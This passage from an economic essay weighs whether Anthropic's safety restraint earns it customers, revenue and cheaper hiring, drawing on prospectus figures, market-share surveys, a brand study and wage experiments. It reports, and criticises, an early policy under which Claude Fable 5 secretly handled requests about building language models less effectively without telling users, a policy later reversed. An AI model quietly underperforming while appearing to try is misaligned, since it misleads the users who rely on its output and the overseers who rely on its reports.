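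The case for paying is weakest for work against catastrophic risk. A buyer can read the published research, but it can't tell how much the research lowers the risk. Even if it knew that Anthropic's work cut by one in a million the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost it \$1 billion, the work would be worth \$1,000 a year to it, and it would get that benefit even if it bought from OpenAI. Some managers may want to support the work anyway, as customers do in Bénabou and Tirole's account of delegated philanthropy, but they would be spending their employer's money, which is what Friedman objected to.

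Some work on catastrophic risk also benefits business customers. Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, separate AI models that look for attempts to get round Claude's rules (jailbreaks) and check its answers. A system that makes it harder to extract instructions for a biological weapon may also make it harder to extract company secrets or hate speech. According to Kahn, many business customers feel that Claude is harder to misuse in all these ways. Anthropic can therefore earn something from its work on catastrophic risk even if no customer pays to reduce that risk. A profit-seeking company would do only the part that benefits customers.

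### When caution costs the customer

Safeguards against dangerous requests also catch legitimate ones. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its restricted Mythos model that has extra safeguards. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, Fable passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. So a company that defends computer networks or develops drugs may choose Fable but get Opus for some of the work it most wanted help with.

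Anthropic went further with requests about building advanced language models. At launch, it said Fable would handle these less effectively, without showing users when this happened. It worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to its technical documentation, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. Anthropic soon backed down, and Fable now hands such requests to Opus and tells the user. By Jensen's test, a model that secretly does less than it could is an unreliable product, even if this rarely happens. The original policy is also poor evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about profit would be happy to hinder its competitors.

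Delays also hurt customers. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, as Yeni Şafak reports, so customers evidently move to new models quickly and a wait of a few months matters to them. In June they lost access to Fable for a while, after the US Department of Commerce restricted its export and Anthropic disabled it for everyone to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government imposed this, so it doesn't count as restraint, but that distinction would have mattered little to a business that had just built a product on Fable.

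### Fable's thirty-day rule

Anthropic's caution conflicted most clearly with its customers' caution over data. Anthropic normally deletes the prompts businesses send through its API, and Claude's replies, within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Some customers had arranged zero data retention, under which the supplier doesn't store this material after answering. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic refused to offer it on those terms. Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those of customers using Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

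According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company stored conversations because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards, and each message in a spying campaign can look harmless on its own. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log that they couldn't alter would record their access. Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

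This was a form of restraint, since Anthropic cited safety in refusing to sell a model on terms that customers wanted. Willing reports that financial, health-care and legal firms could not adopt Fable. Customers who had gone through Amazon to avoid relying on Anthropic's security had particular reason to object, because Amazon's launch notice warned that their data would leave Amazon's "security boundary", according to the forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. Anthropic says the data now stays with Amazon. Microsoft offered Fable to its cloud customers but stopped its employees from using it while its lawyers studied the terms. *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that employees could still use Claude models with zero data retention.

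In August OpenAI announced a way of monitoring for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic gave way on 1 September. Under its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of misuse and alert the customer's staff, who investigate. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, many of whom insisted that only their own staff read flagged conversations, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal papers and drug-safety reports. Eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention in the meantime. By late November Anthropic had begun rolling out an early version, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

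Some of the customers with the strictest standards of their own resisted a measure intended to protect the public, which complicates the idea that buyers reward restraint. They objected to their supplier holding the data, but they don't seem to have minded the monitoring itself, which can also detect stolen passwords. Anthropic says they generally understood its value. Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, so there is no price to show how much the monitoring is worth to them.

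It is hard to say whether the public lost any protection. A bank that investigates its own alerts has every reason to catch an intruder or a rogue employee. It has less reason to be thorough if it is responsible for the misuse itself, but that is probably much rarer.

In June, Stratechery offered a less charitable explanation of the rule. Records of real use are valuable for training models. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored conversations, but it didn't hand them to a third party, which would have made the promise harder to break. Stratechery suspected that Anthropic would eventually train on them unless the rule drove many customers away. Anthropic has since agreed to let customers hold this data themselves, but this is only weak evidence against the suspicion, because by then customers had complained and its main rival had announced more attractive terms.

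Engadget reports that Anthropic named the retention policy as a risk to its success. Mowshowitz places the discussion on page 49 of the prospectus and mentions the policy as one of several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with some unpopular Claude models and an impressive new OpenAI model. That makes it impossible to tell from the quarterly figures how many sales Anthropic lost because of the policy.

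### Reassured buyers and an alarmed public

Anthropic's warnings about AI may have opposite effects on different audiences. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that engineers, safety researchers, investors and enterprise buyers took talk of catastrophic risk as a sign of diligence, while the general public learned to associate AI with disaster. She describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had taken it for satire.

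The evidence for this split is thin. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Both polls measure opinions about AI in general, and neither shows that Anthropic's warnings caused those opinions. Amodei blames them on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised, such as cures for diseases. Gioino concedes that the professional audience was arguably always going to trust Anthropic's motives. If so, the warnings may have won over very few buyers.

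If she is right about the public, though, the damage could extend to business sales. People who try Claude at home and then ask for it at work are members of the public, and so are the customers of any bank that puts a chatbot on its website. Someone frightened off by the tombstones may never suggest Claude to an employer, and Anthropic would then lose the sale before a security team had read about its safeguards.

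## How much of Anthropic's revenue its safety reputation explains

Anthropic took in \$16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the \$1.16 billion of a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts revenue at \$11.56 billion in the second quarter and \$16.96 billion in the third. (Press reports had given \$16.8 billion for the third quarter before Anthropic amended its prospectus on 2 November.)

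Customers that spend at least \$100,000 a year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, PYMNTS reports, and they include more than half of the 500 largest American companies. Financial Express reports that there were more than 11,900 of these customers at the end of September, up from about 950 a year earlier.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much. Companies usually calculate this measure by dividing what those customers pay now by what they paid then, counting customers who have left as zero and excluding new ones. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, had estimated the figure at between 140% and 170% before the prospectus came out.

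Total revenue over the twelve months to September was about 13 times that of the previous twelve months. If existing customers multiplied their spending by nine, they account for roughly 9/13 of the new total, or about 70%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures may not cover quite the same customers and periods. A reputation should matter most to buyers who haven't tried the product, but most of Anthropic's revenue seems to come from organisations that had been using Claude for at least a year. Reputation could still matter when they expand, because a bank that let fifty programmers use Claude and now wants it to answer customers' complaints will probably have to go back to its security team.

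Little of Anthropic's revenue is locked in. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that 83% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and that many of the main ones have no long-term contract. Revenue should therefore respond fairly quickly to whatever these customers care about.

### Market share depends on what one counts

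The best-known estimate of Anthropic's lead comes from *2026* (2026), the investment firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on business spending on AI. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on access to models through an API (which lets their own software use a model), up from 40% a year earlier. OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers for Menlo in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

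Menlo is an investor in Anthropic (Asianet Newsable, *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers at companies with revenue of at least \$500 million, when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model, and found OpenAI well ahead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*, OpenAI had about 56% of these companies' spending on models, and the officers expected its share to be 53% in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Each investor's survey favours the company it invested in, although the surveys differ in date, company size and what they count as spending.

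Two other sources have no such stake. Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, tracks the share of American businesses on its platform that pay each supplier. *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), from the newsletter Econ Lab, which publishes Ramp's index, reports that 42.4% of these businesses paid Anthropic in June 2026 and 39.5% paid OpenAI. The technology outlet VentureBeat surveyed 169 people at organisations with 100 or more employees about AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports the August results and Ramp's figures for that month.

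| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise spending on models through APIs, September 2026 (Menlo) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Spending on models at 100 large companies, their forecast for 2026 (Andreessen Horowitz) | 18% | 53% | 18% |
| American businesses on Ramp that pay the supplier, August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | not given |
| Organisations that name it as their main platform for agents, August 2026 (VentureBeat) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

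Most of these figures could be right at once. A software company whose programmers run Claude all day may spend thousands of times as much as a law firm with a few subscriptions, but Ramp counts each company once. VentureBeat's 11% deserves little weight, because the leader in its ranking changed from Anthropic in June to Microsoft in July and OpenAI in August as the sample changed.

Anthropic has sold a great deal, and a sceptic who thinks restraint pays would like to attribute some of those sales to it.

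### What it means for a reputation to explain revenue

Anthropic's safety reputation explains the revenue the company would have lost if it had sold the same models at the same prices but buyers had thought it no more careful than its rivals. The return on restraint, $S$ in the earlier formula, is smaller because it includes only the profit on those sales, and only the part of the reputation that comes from holding back rather than from reliable models or published research.

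Good products and good reputations are not rivals for a fixed total. Suppose that the chance of a buyer choosing Claude over one competitor is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + r)}},$$

where $q$ is how much better Claude is at the buyer's tasks and $r$ is what Anthropic's reputation is worth on the same scale. Let $r$ be 0.5. (The numbers are again invented.) If the two models are equally good, $q$ is 0 and the reputation raises Claude's chance from 50% to 62%. If Claude is far behind, at $q = -3$, the chance rises only from about 5% to 8%. If it is far ahead, at $q = 3$, it rises from 95% to 97%. The same reputation therefore decides many contracts when models are close and few when they aren't.

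In the model, a reputation has little effect until the product is competitive. Anthropic had presented itself as the careful company since 2021, but its revenue only took off once Claude became good at writing code. This timing shows that reputation wasn't enough by itself, but if the model is right, it doesn't show that the reputation was worthless.

Even a small share of Anthropic's revenue would be a lot of money. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to about \$68 billion, so if the reputation explained just 2% of that, it would bring in about \$1.4 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of about 15% for the quarter, and at that rate the profit would be some \$200 million. The real figure could be higher, since training a model costs the same however many people buy it. It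 could also be lower, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity, and extra customers are worth less when it has to rent expensive machines to serve them. It bought \$5 billion worth of capacity on short-term commitments, at much higher prices than under long contracts, and named this as a main cause of its operating loss that quarter.

### Coding, clouds, enthusiasts and a few giants

Coding is the most obvious alternative explanation, because Claude was strong in coding and that part of the market grew most. Anthropic's revenue run rate went from nearly \$1 billion in December 2024 to \$3 billion at the end of May 2025, and Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025) attributed much of the business demand to code generation. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) credits later growth particularly to Claude Code, Anthropic's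 coding tool. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend \$34 billion a year on coding applications, more than on any other kind, and that spending on the AI companies' own coding agents grew from \$1 billion to \$24 billion in a year.

Programmers can also judge a model for themselves more easily than most users. They can run the code and see whether it works, often within minutes, so they rely less on the supplier's reputation. Security is an exception, since a flaw may stay hidden for years.

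Availability through the big cloud companies must account for some sales too. The share of revenue that came through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). With Microsoft included, it was 48% in the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports. A company that already rents servers from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill. Anthropic pays for this help. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar they brought in during 2025. (Anthropic counts the full dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions, while Anthropic says that it follows established accounting practice.)

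But how a customer bought Claude doesn't show why they chose it. A hospital that had already settled on Claude might buy it through Amazon because the paperwork was easier. Other customers may have tried Claude only because an Amazon salesperson suggested it. The 48% includes both kinds of sale, and the published accounts don't separate them.

In its prospectus, Anthropic emphasizes word of mouth as an explanation for its sales, with individual users bringing Claude to work because they found it useful. Some of these users may have first tried Claude because they approved of the company. If so, attributing every customer won through word of mouth to the product would include some sales that began with Anthropic's reputation.

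A few customers are so large that their reasons for buying may matter more than those of thousands of others. Business Standard reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, two customers together provided about a fifth, which would be more than \$3 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the five biggest customers provided about 25% over the first nine months of the year, and none provided more than 10%. Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers therefore seems to be easing.

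Observers widely believe the two customers are SpaceX and Microsoft, according to The New Republic (2026). If so, both also supply Anthropic with computing power. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic has committed to pay \$120.5 billion to a SpaceX subsidiary and \$44.9 billion to Microsoft. Customers of this size can test a model for months and negotiate whatever terms they need, so they have less need to rely on a supplier's reputation. They might still want a supplier that won't embarrass them. But admiration for Anthropic's caution is unlikely to be the main reason for billions of dollars of trade between companies with such close business ties.

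Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from developers who would prefer it to be less careful because they use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, Asianet Newsable reports, but hasn't disclosed how much revenue it brings in. These developers have no reason to pay extra for a supplier that tries to stop them.

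### What buyers say about their reasons

Surveys of buyers mostly point to capability. The chief information officers in Andreessen Horowitz's survey said rapid model improvements since the second half of 2024 had driven adoption. They ranked Anthropic first for software development and data analysis, and OpenAI first for chatbots, internal knowledge and customer support. Menlo Ventures, which has an interest in favouring Anthropic because it is an investor, summarises the market as "money follows capability".

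Andreessen Horowitz's survey mentions trust, but mostly in ways that don't favour Anthropic over OpenAI. The Decoder reports that trust in leading AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had grown over the previous two years. Of the companies surveyed, 65% preferred to buy applications from established suppliers, citing trust, better integration with existing systems and easier procurement. That preference would favour Microsoft over a five-year-old company like Anthropic. TechRadar's *OpenAI models are the top favorites for enterprise users right now* lists "higher trust" among the benefits that buyers saw in reasoning models, along with quicker results and less effort spent on wording prompts, but this kind of trust comes from how well the model works.

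Buyers often say they worry about depending on a supplier. VentureBeat asked its 169 respondents for their main concern about letting a model's maker control the system that coordinates their agents. The most common answer, at 28%, was inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose being locked in to one vendor. Zapier, which makes automation software, polled 500 American executives and found that 47% thought their organisation would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service, ITPro reports. Sudden price rises worried 41%. A customer with these fears might see a supplier's readiness to withhold a model as another way to lose access to it.

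Reasons given in a survey are poor evidence of what decided a purchase. A manager may say "capability" because it sounds like a serious reason, even if the real reason was that the chief executive felt better about Anthropic. The answers also depend on the choices offered. Still, the reasons reported from these surveys don't include a supplier holding models back.

### Morning Consult's study of the brand

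Anthropic does better when researchers ask what buyers associate with it. In *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage*, Pink describes a Morning Consult study of eight AI brands among IT decision-makers and general business decision-makers. The researchers looked at which brands came to mind for each of 18 needs or occasions that might lead someone to buy AI, such as wanting a system that will satisfy auditors.

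Anthropic had about 2% of these associations, the smallest share of the eight brands. More than 40% of buyers didn't think of it for any of the 18 occasions, and about half had never used it. Those who had used it linked it to about nine of the occasions, nearly as many as Google's users linked to Google. Between 52% and 53% of buyers said they would definitely or probably use it in the following year, the highest figure among the smaller brands.

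The study also scores each brand on each occasion. Such scores normally compare how many people link a brand to an occasion with how many would be expected to, given how well known the brand is and how popular the occasion is. Among technology buyers, Anthropic scored +6 for "governed innovation" and +11 for helping an organisation agree on how to adopt AI. Business buyers gave it +6 for "audit-ready governance" and +3 for reliability. Google and OpenAI both scored between −4 and −6 on governance.

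This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic's reputation is distinctive, but Anthropic can have a positive score even if fewer buyers associate good governance with it than with Google. Suppose the expected shares of buyers who make that association are 60% for Google and 20% for Anthropic, and the actual shares are 55% and 26%. Google then scores −5 and Anthropic +6, although about twice as many buyers associate good governance with Google.

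On "trustworthy AI", the occasion that Pink ranks as the most important of the 18, Anthropic scored only +1 among technology buyers and −1 among business buyers. These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that a general reputation for safety brings in customers. The governance scores relate more to what auditors and compliance staff want than to withholding models. Anthropic scored lowest on delivering measurable value, with −5 and −7, which is hard to explain if buyers choose it purely for performance.

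Pink gives no date, sample size or question wording, so nobody can tell how many of the differences are larger than chance would produce. Pink also doesn't connect the scores with purchases, and people who already use Claude may think well of its governance because they like Claude. If the study is at all recent, it also shows that a company can be among the largest sellers of AI to businesses while many buyers barely think of it, which is possible if a few enthusiastic customers spend a great deal. A reputation can't have influenced buyers who don't know the company, but it may have influenced the few who spend the most. A survey that counts every manager equally would not show this.

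### New models and a slower summer

Anthropic earns most of its revenue, more than 80% according to Yeni Şafak, from models less than six months old. This might seem to count against reputation as an explanation for that revenue, because the company's reputation covers its old models as well as its new ones. Customers who cared mostly about reputation would have less reason to keep switching to its newest models.

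The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, however. It shows that customers prefer new Claude models to old ones, but the sceptic needs to know why they prefer Claude to ChatGPT. A customer who chose Anthropic for its caution would also want its best model. Some users may also have switched only because an application moved them to the newest model by default.

In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were running Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its latest models at the time, while only 46% of OpenAI's were running the latest version of GPT-5.2. The Decoder reports that many companies stayed with older models because these worked well enough. Anthropic's customers therefore seem to care more than most about having the best available model, and would probably leave for a better one from any other company.

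The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how customers react when Anthropic's models disappoint. Revenue grew by about 146% from the first quarter to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to the unpopularity of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to an impressive rival, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, sales follow product quality closely, and Anthropic's safety reputation wasn't strong enough to make up for models that people liked less.

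Customer spending offers some support for this. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September, for the first time since February 2024, according to Marshall. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had sped up after Astra's launch, although OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models. OpenAI's worse-than-expected result on governance in Morning Consult's study doesn't seem to have held it back.

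But the change on OpenRouter came only in the last month of the quarter, so Astra can't explain much of a slowdown over all three months. Besides the data-retention rule for Fable, Mowshowitz mentions the claim that businesses use less AI in summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. A shortage of computing power may have limited what Anthropic could sell. Growth of 146% in a quarter is also very hard to repeat, whatever customers think of the models.

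If the retention rule slowed growth that quarter, restraint was reducing sales. Anthropic's safety reputation could still have brought in some customers while the conduct behind it drove others away. The slowdown fits less well with the idea that customers were buying mainly caution, because a stricter rule should then have attracted them.

This evidence suggests that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on what its models can do, and that its safety reputation adds some, probably more among regulated customers than among software companies. The evidence doesn't support a specific percentage, because it is compatible with an effect of either 2% or 10%, a difference of more than \$5 billion a year in revenue at Anthropic's present size.

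### How to isolate the effect of reputation

A price premium could help show how much Anthropic's safety reputation is worth. If customers paid more for Claude than for another company's model that did equally well on the same tasks, the difference would be an upper limit on what they pay for the reputation, because it would also include things like convenience. But equal models are hard to find. Closed models cost an average of about \$0.70 per million tokens (the small pieces of text in which suppliers measure use), against \$0.13 for open ones, according to 岳, but the closed models are generally more capable. There are also only a handful of leading suppliers, so any other difference between Anthropic and the rest could explain a premium as well as safety could. A company might also use its reputation to win more customers at the same price, which would produce no premium.

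Records of won and lost contracts would be better evidence. Suppose Anthropic collected 400 cases in which Claude and a rival scored almost the same in the buyer's trial, and Anthropic won 240 of the contracts, or 60%. If buyers were indifferent, chance would almost never produce so many wins. The extra wins might still come from a better sales team or the buyer's existing Amazon account, so Anthropic could then compare close contests before and after a well-known act of restraint. If its win rate rose after it withheld Mythos, and rose most among banks and hospitals, a better sales team would be hard to accept as the explanation.

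Salespeople's notes on why they won or lost a contract would be less reliable. A salesperson would rather blame a loss on the price than on the pitch, and may be inclined to credit a win to the company's mission if that mission is famous.

Researchers could also run an experiment that doesn't require access to Anthropic's files. They would ask real purchasing managers to choose between pairs of invented suppliers, randomly varying details such as the price, the model's score on the manager's own kind of task, the rules on stored data and whether the supplier had ever withheld a model. Suppose two identical suppliers each attract 50% of choices, but a record of restraint raises one supplier's share to 54% and a 10% price cut raises it to 60%. The record of restraint would then be worth about as much to these managers as a 4% discount. If every Anthropic customer valued restraint equally, a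 discount of that size would have been worth nearly \$700 million on the third quarter's revenue.

The experiment would need to describe the disadvantages of restraint. A manager may like a supplier that "withheld a dangerous model" but feel differently about one that "withheld its best model from you for three months". The experiment should also describe reliability separately from restraint. Otherwise, managers will assume that a cautious company makes a more dependable chatbot, and the researchers will measure the value of that assumption.

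People also tend to spend imaginary money more freely than their employer's. Anthropic could avoid this problem by telling a randomly chosen half of its prospective customers about the models it has held back, leaving this out of its sales presentations to the other half, and counting the contracts each group signs. With thousands of prospective customers a year, even a modest difference would be detectable. The result would still understate the value of Anthropic's reputation, because many customers in the second group would have heard about Mythos in the news.

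## Whether safety makes AI researchers cheaper to hire and keep

Restraint could lower a company's staff costs, the $H$ in the sceptic's formula, if researchers who admire that restraint accept less pay or stay longer. Economists have used experiments to measure how much pay people give up for work they approve of, but none of these experiments involved AI researchers.

### The price of a job people like

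A *compensating differential* is the pay that a worker gives up for an attractive feature of a job, or the extra pay they demand for an unattractive one. If researchers dislike working for careless AI companies, a careful company can hire them for less than a careless one can.

How much a company's safety reputation saves it on pay depends on how many people it needs. If 500 researchers would each give up \$100,000 a year to work for the most careful company, and everyone else would give up nothing, a company that needs 400 people can hire them all at \$100,000 below the market rate. A company that needs 2,000 has to pay at least 1,500 of them the full rate, and it loses the discount on the other 500 too unless it pays them less than their colleagues for the same work. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's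 Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It may have had a discount when it was small and lost it as it grew.

Comparing salaries at different companies won't reveal the differential. Able people tend to get both higher pay and more of what they like, and the feature they like may also make them more productive. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, explains how the economist Scott Stern modelled this for companies that let their scientists take part in open science. In his model, a scientist of ability $\gamma$ earns

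$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\varphi\beta - \alpha)S,$$

where $S$ is 1 if the company allows open science and 0 if it doesn't. Here $\beta_0$ is productivity without open science, $\beta$ is what open science adds to it, $\varphi$ is the share of that gain that goes to the scientist, and $\alpha$ is how much scientists value the freedom for its own sake. Pay is lower at the open company only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\varphi\beta$.

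The same could be true of safety research. Suppose it adds 30 to a researcher's productivity, the researcher gets half of that in pay, and the researcher would give up 10 in pay to work somewhere that does it. A company that does safety research then pays 5 more than other companies, but it would pay 15 more if researchers didn't care about working somewhere that does it. So Anthropic could pay more than its rivals and still save money because of its reputation.

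### Scientists who pay to publish

Stern's 2004 study controlled for differences in ability by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first research job after a doctorate, and analysed 164 offers to the 66 who had more than one. For each offer he recorded the salary, whether the employer would let the biologist publish, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the biologist could continue an existing project.

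Comparing offers across different people misleadingly showed no sign that scientists gave up pay for this freedom. But when Stern compared offers to the same person, the employers that were friendlier to science offered lower salaries, even when he left out universities. The method assumes that all the offers were equally serious and that the science-friendly employers weren't also attractive for some other reason, such as a shorter working week.

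*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, asked about industry jobs that allow publishing and jobs that restrict it. The scientists differed widely in how much extra pay they would need to accept the restriction, and some would have accepted it without any. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job needed less than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More capable and better-trained scientists needed more.

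If AI researchers are similar, a safety reputation will save a company a lot on some of them and nothing on others, and it may save the most on the most able. But publishing earns a scientist personal credit that may lead to a better job, and a researcher gets no such benefit when an employer withholds a model. A cautious company may even stop its researchers from publishing work it considers dangerous, and if they are like Stern's biologists, it will have to pay them more to make up for it.

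### What a few sentences about charity did to wage demands

Two sets of experiments tested the effect of an employer's good conduct outside the job itself, which is closer to a safety reputation. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited people for small online jobs and told a random selection of them about the employer's social responsibility.

In her first experiment, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a fictitious company offered a one-minute task interpreting images. Workers stated the lowest payment they would accept, from nothing to 30 cents. The company then picked a payment at random and gave the job to anyone willing to take that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. In the analysis, the lowest acceptable payment averaged 14.0 cents among the 342 workers who had read a message about corporate giving and 15.8 cents among the 92 who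 had not. The difference of about 12% was only marginally significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it.

The message had a clearer effect on the best workers, those with a perfect approval rating from past employers. Without it, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up about 6 of those cents. This matters for AI companies because they compete hardest for a small number of exceptional people.

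Her second experiment was more realistic. A real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers, and 79 applicants submitted bids. Those who read that the company aimed to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid \$73 on average, 44% less than the \$131 average for the rest. A few very high bids account for part of this gap, which fell to about \$33 after Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent service to consumers, and she couldn't separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of the social and environmental aims.

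Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied who applies for such jobs. They set up a real data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities and sent details to more than 1,100 people who replied. They randomly offered either \$11 or \$15 an hour. At each wage, one of two versions of the letter included four sentences explaining that some of the firm's clients were charities, which it charged at cost. Those sentences raised applications by 24%, while the extra \$4 an hour raised them by 32%.

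They then hired 170 of the applicants to describe street photographs over ten days. The people who had read about the charities worked faster and more accurately, and the economists estimated that their work cost about 25% less per unit. On these figures, a firm with more than 411 such workers could profitably spend \$1 million a year on social responsibility. That is about \$2,400 a worker, roughly a tenth of a full-time salary at the wages on offer. The saving came from attracting better workers, so a comparison of pay would not show it. Social responsibility may also have bad effects, and Hedblom and colleagues cite an experiment in which it led some employees to misbehave.

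These experiments make it plausible that a safety reputation helps with hiring, but they don't show how much it would help Anthropic. A worker who gives up two cents on a one-minute task may behave very differently when a million-dollar salary is at stake. The workers' reasons may also differ from those of AI researchers. In Burbano's first experiment, workers who took the charity message as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less pay, while feeling good about the employer made no clear difference. Even someone who cares only about money could react that way. AI researchers don't have to judge an employer from a few sentences, since they can ask a company's employees how it treats them before accepting a job.

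### SignalFire's 80%

The most widely quoted evidence about AI companies comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in startups that apply AI and tracks careers partly to help them hire. In May 2025 it published two-year retention rates, the share of hires still at the company two years after joining. The rate was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

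According to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025), the people in the Anthropic group joined between 2021 and early 2023. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes them as hired over the previous two years, which can't be right for a two-year retention rate. Even if nobody has left since the end of 2024, at least 82% of Anthropic's present staff joined after that date. The 80% retention rate therefore describes a small, early group, hired when the company's business prospects were very uncertain. SignalFire still gave Anthropic's rate as 80% in advice for start-ups published in January 2026.

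The data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people may not keep up to date. Jackson mentions two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing theirs. The retention figures also cover employees in general, not only researchers. Meta's 64% is a poor guide to how many AI researchers chose to leave, because it covers the whole company. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. Meta also laid off thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, and profiles don't usually show whether someone resigned or lost their job.

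Anthropic's 2-point lead over DeepMind could easily be luck. If SignalFire counted 200 Anthropic hires (an invented number), chance alone could move the rate by about 5 points in either direction. DeepMind's figure may also be too high, because it reportedly paid some researchers through non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months, during which they may still have appeared as employees on LinkedIn. The 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance. It is also surprising, because Nolan reports that OpenAI offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than \$2 million and additional equity of \$20 million or more to stop them from joining a start-up founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

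But OpenAI's employees had unusually good alternatives. Its former technology chief, Mira Murati, hired 20 of them for her own start-up before announcing it. So OpenAI's lower rate may partly reflect how easily its staff could raise money for new companies, rather than Anthropic's staff admiring their employer's caution.

### Why 8 to 1 may mean 2 to 1

SignalFire also reported that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, it gave a ratio of nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. It didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of the companies. If the ratios only compare the numbers of people who moved, they exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because a larger company has more people who could leave.

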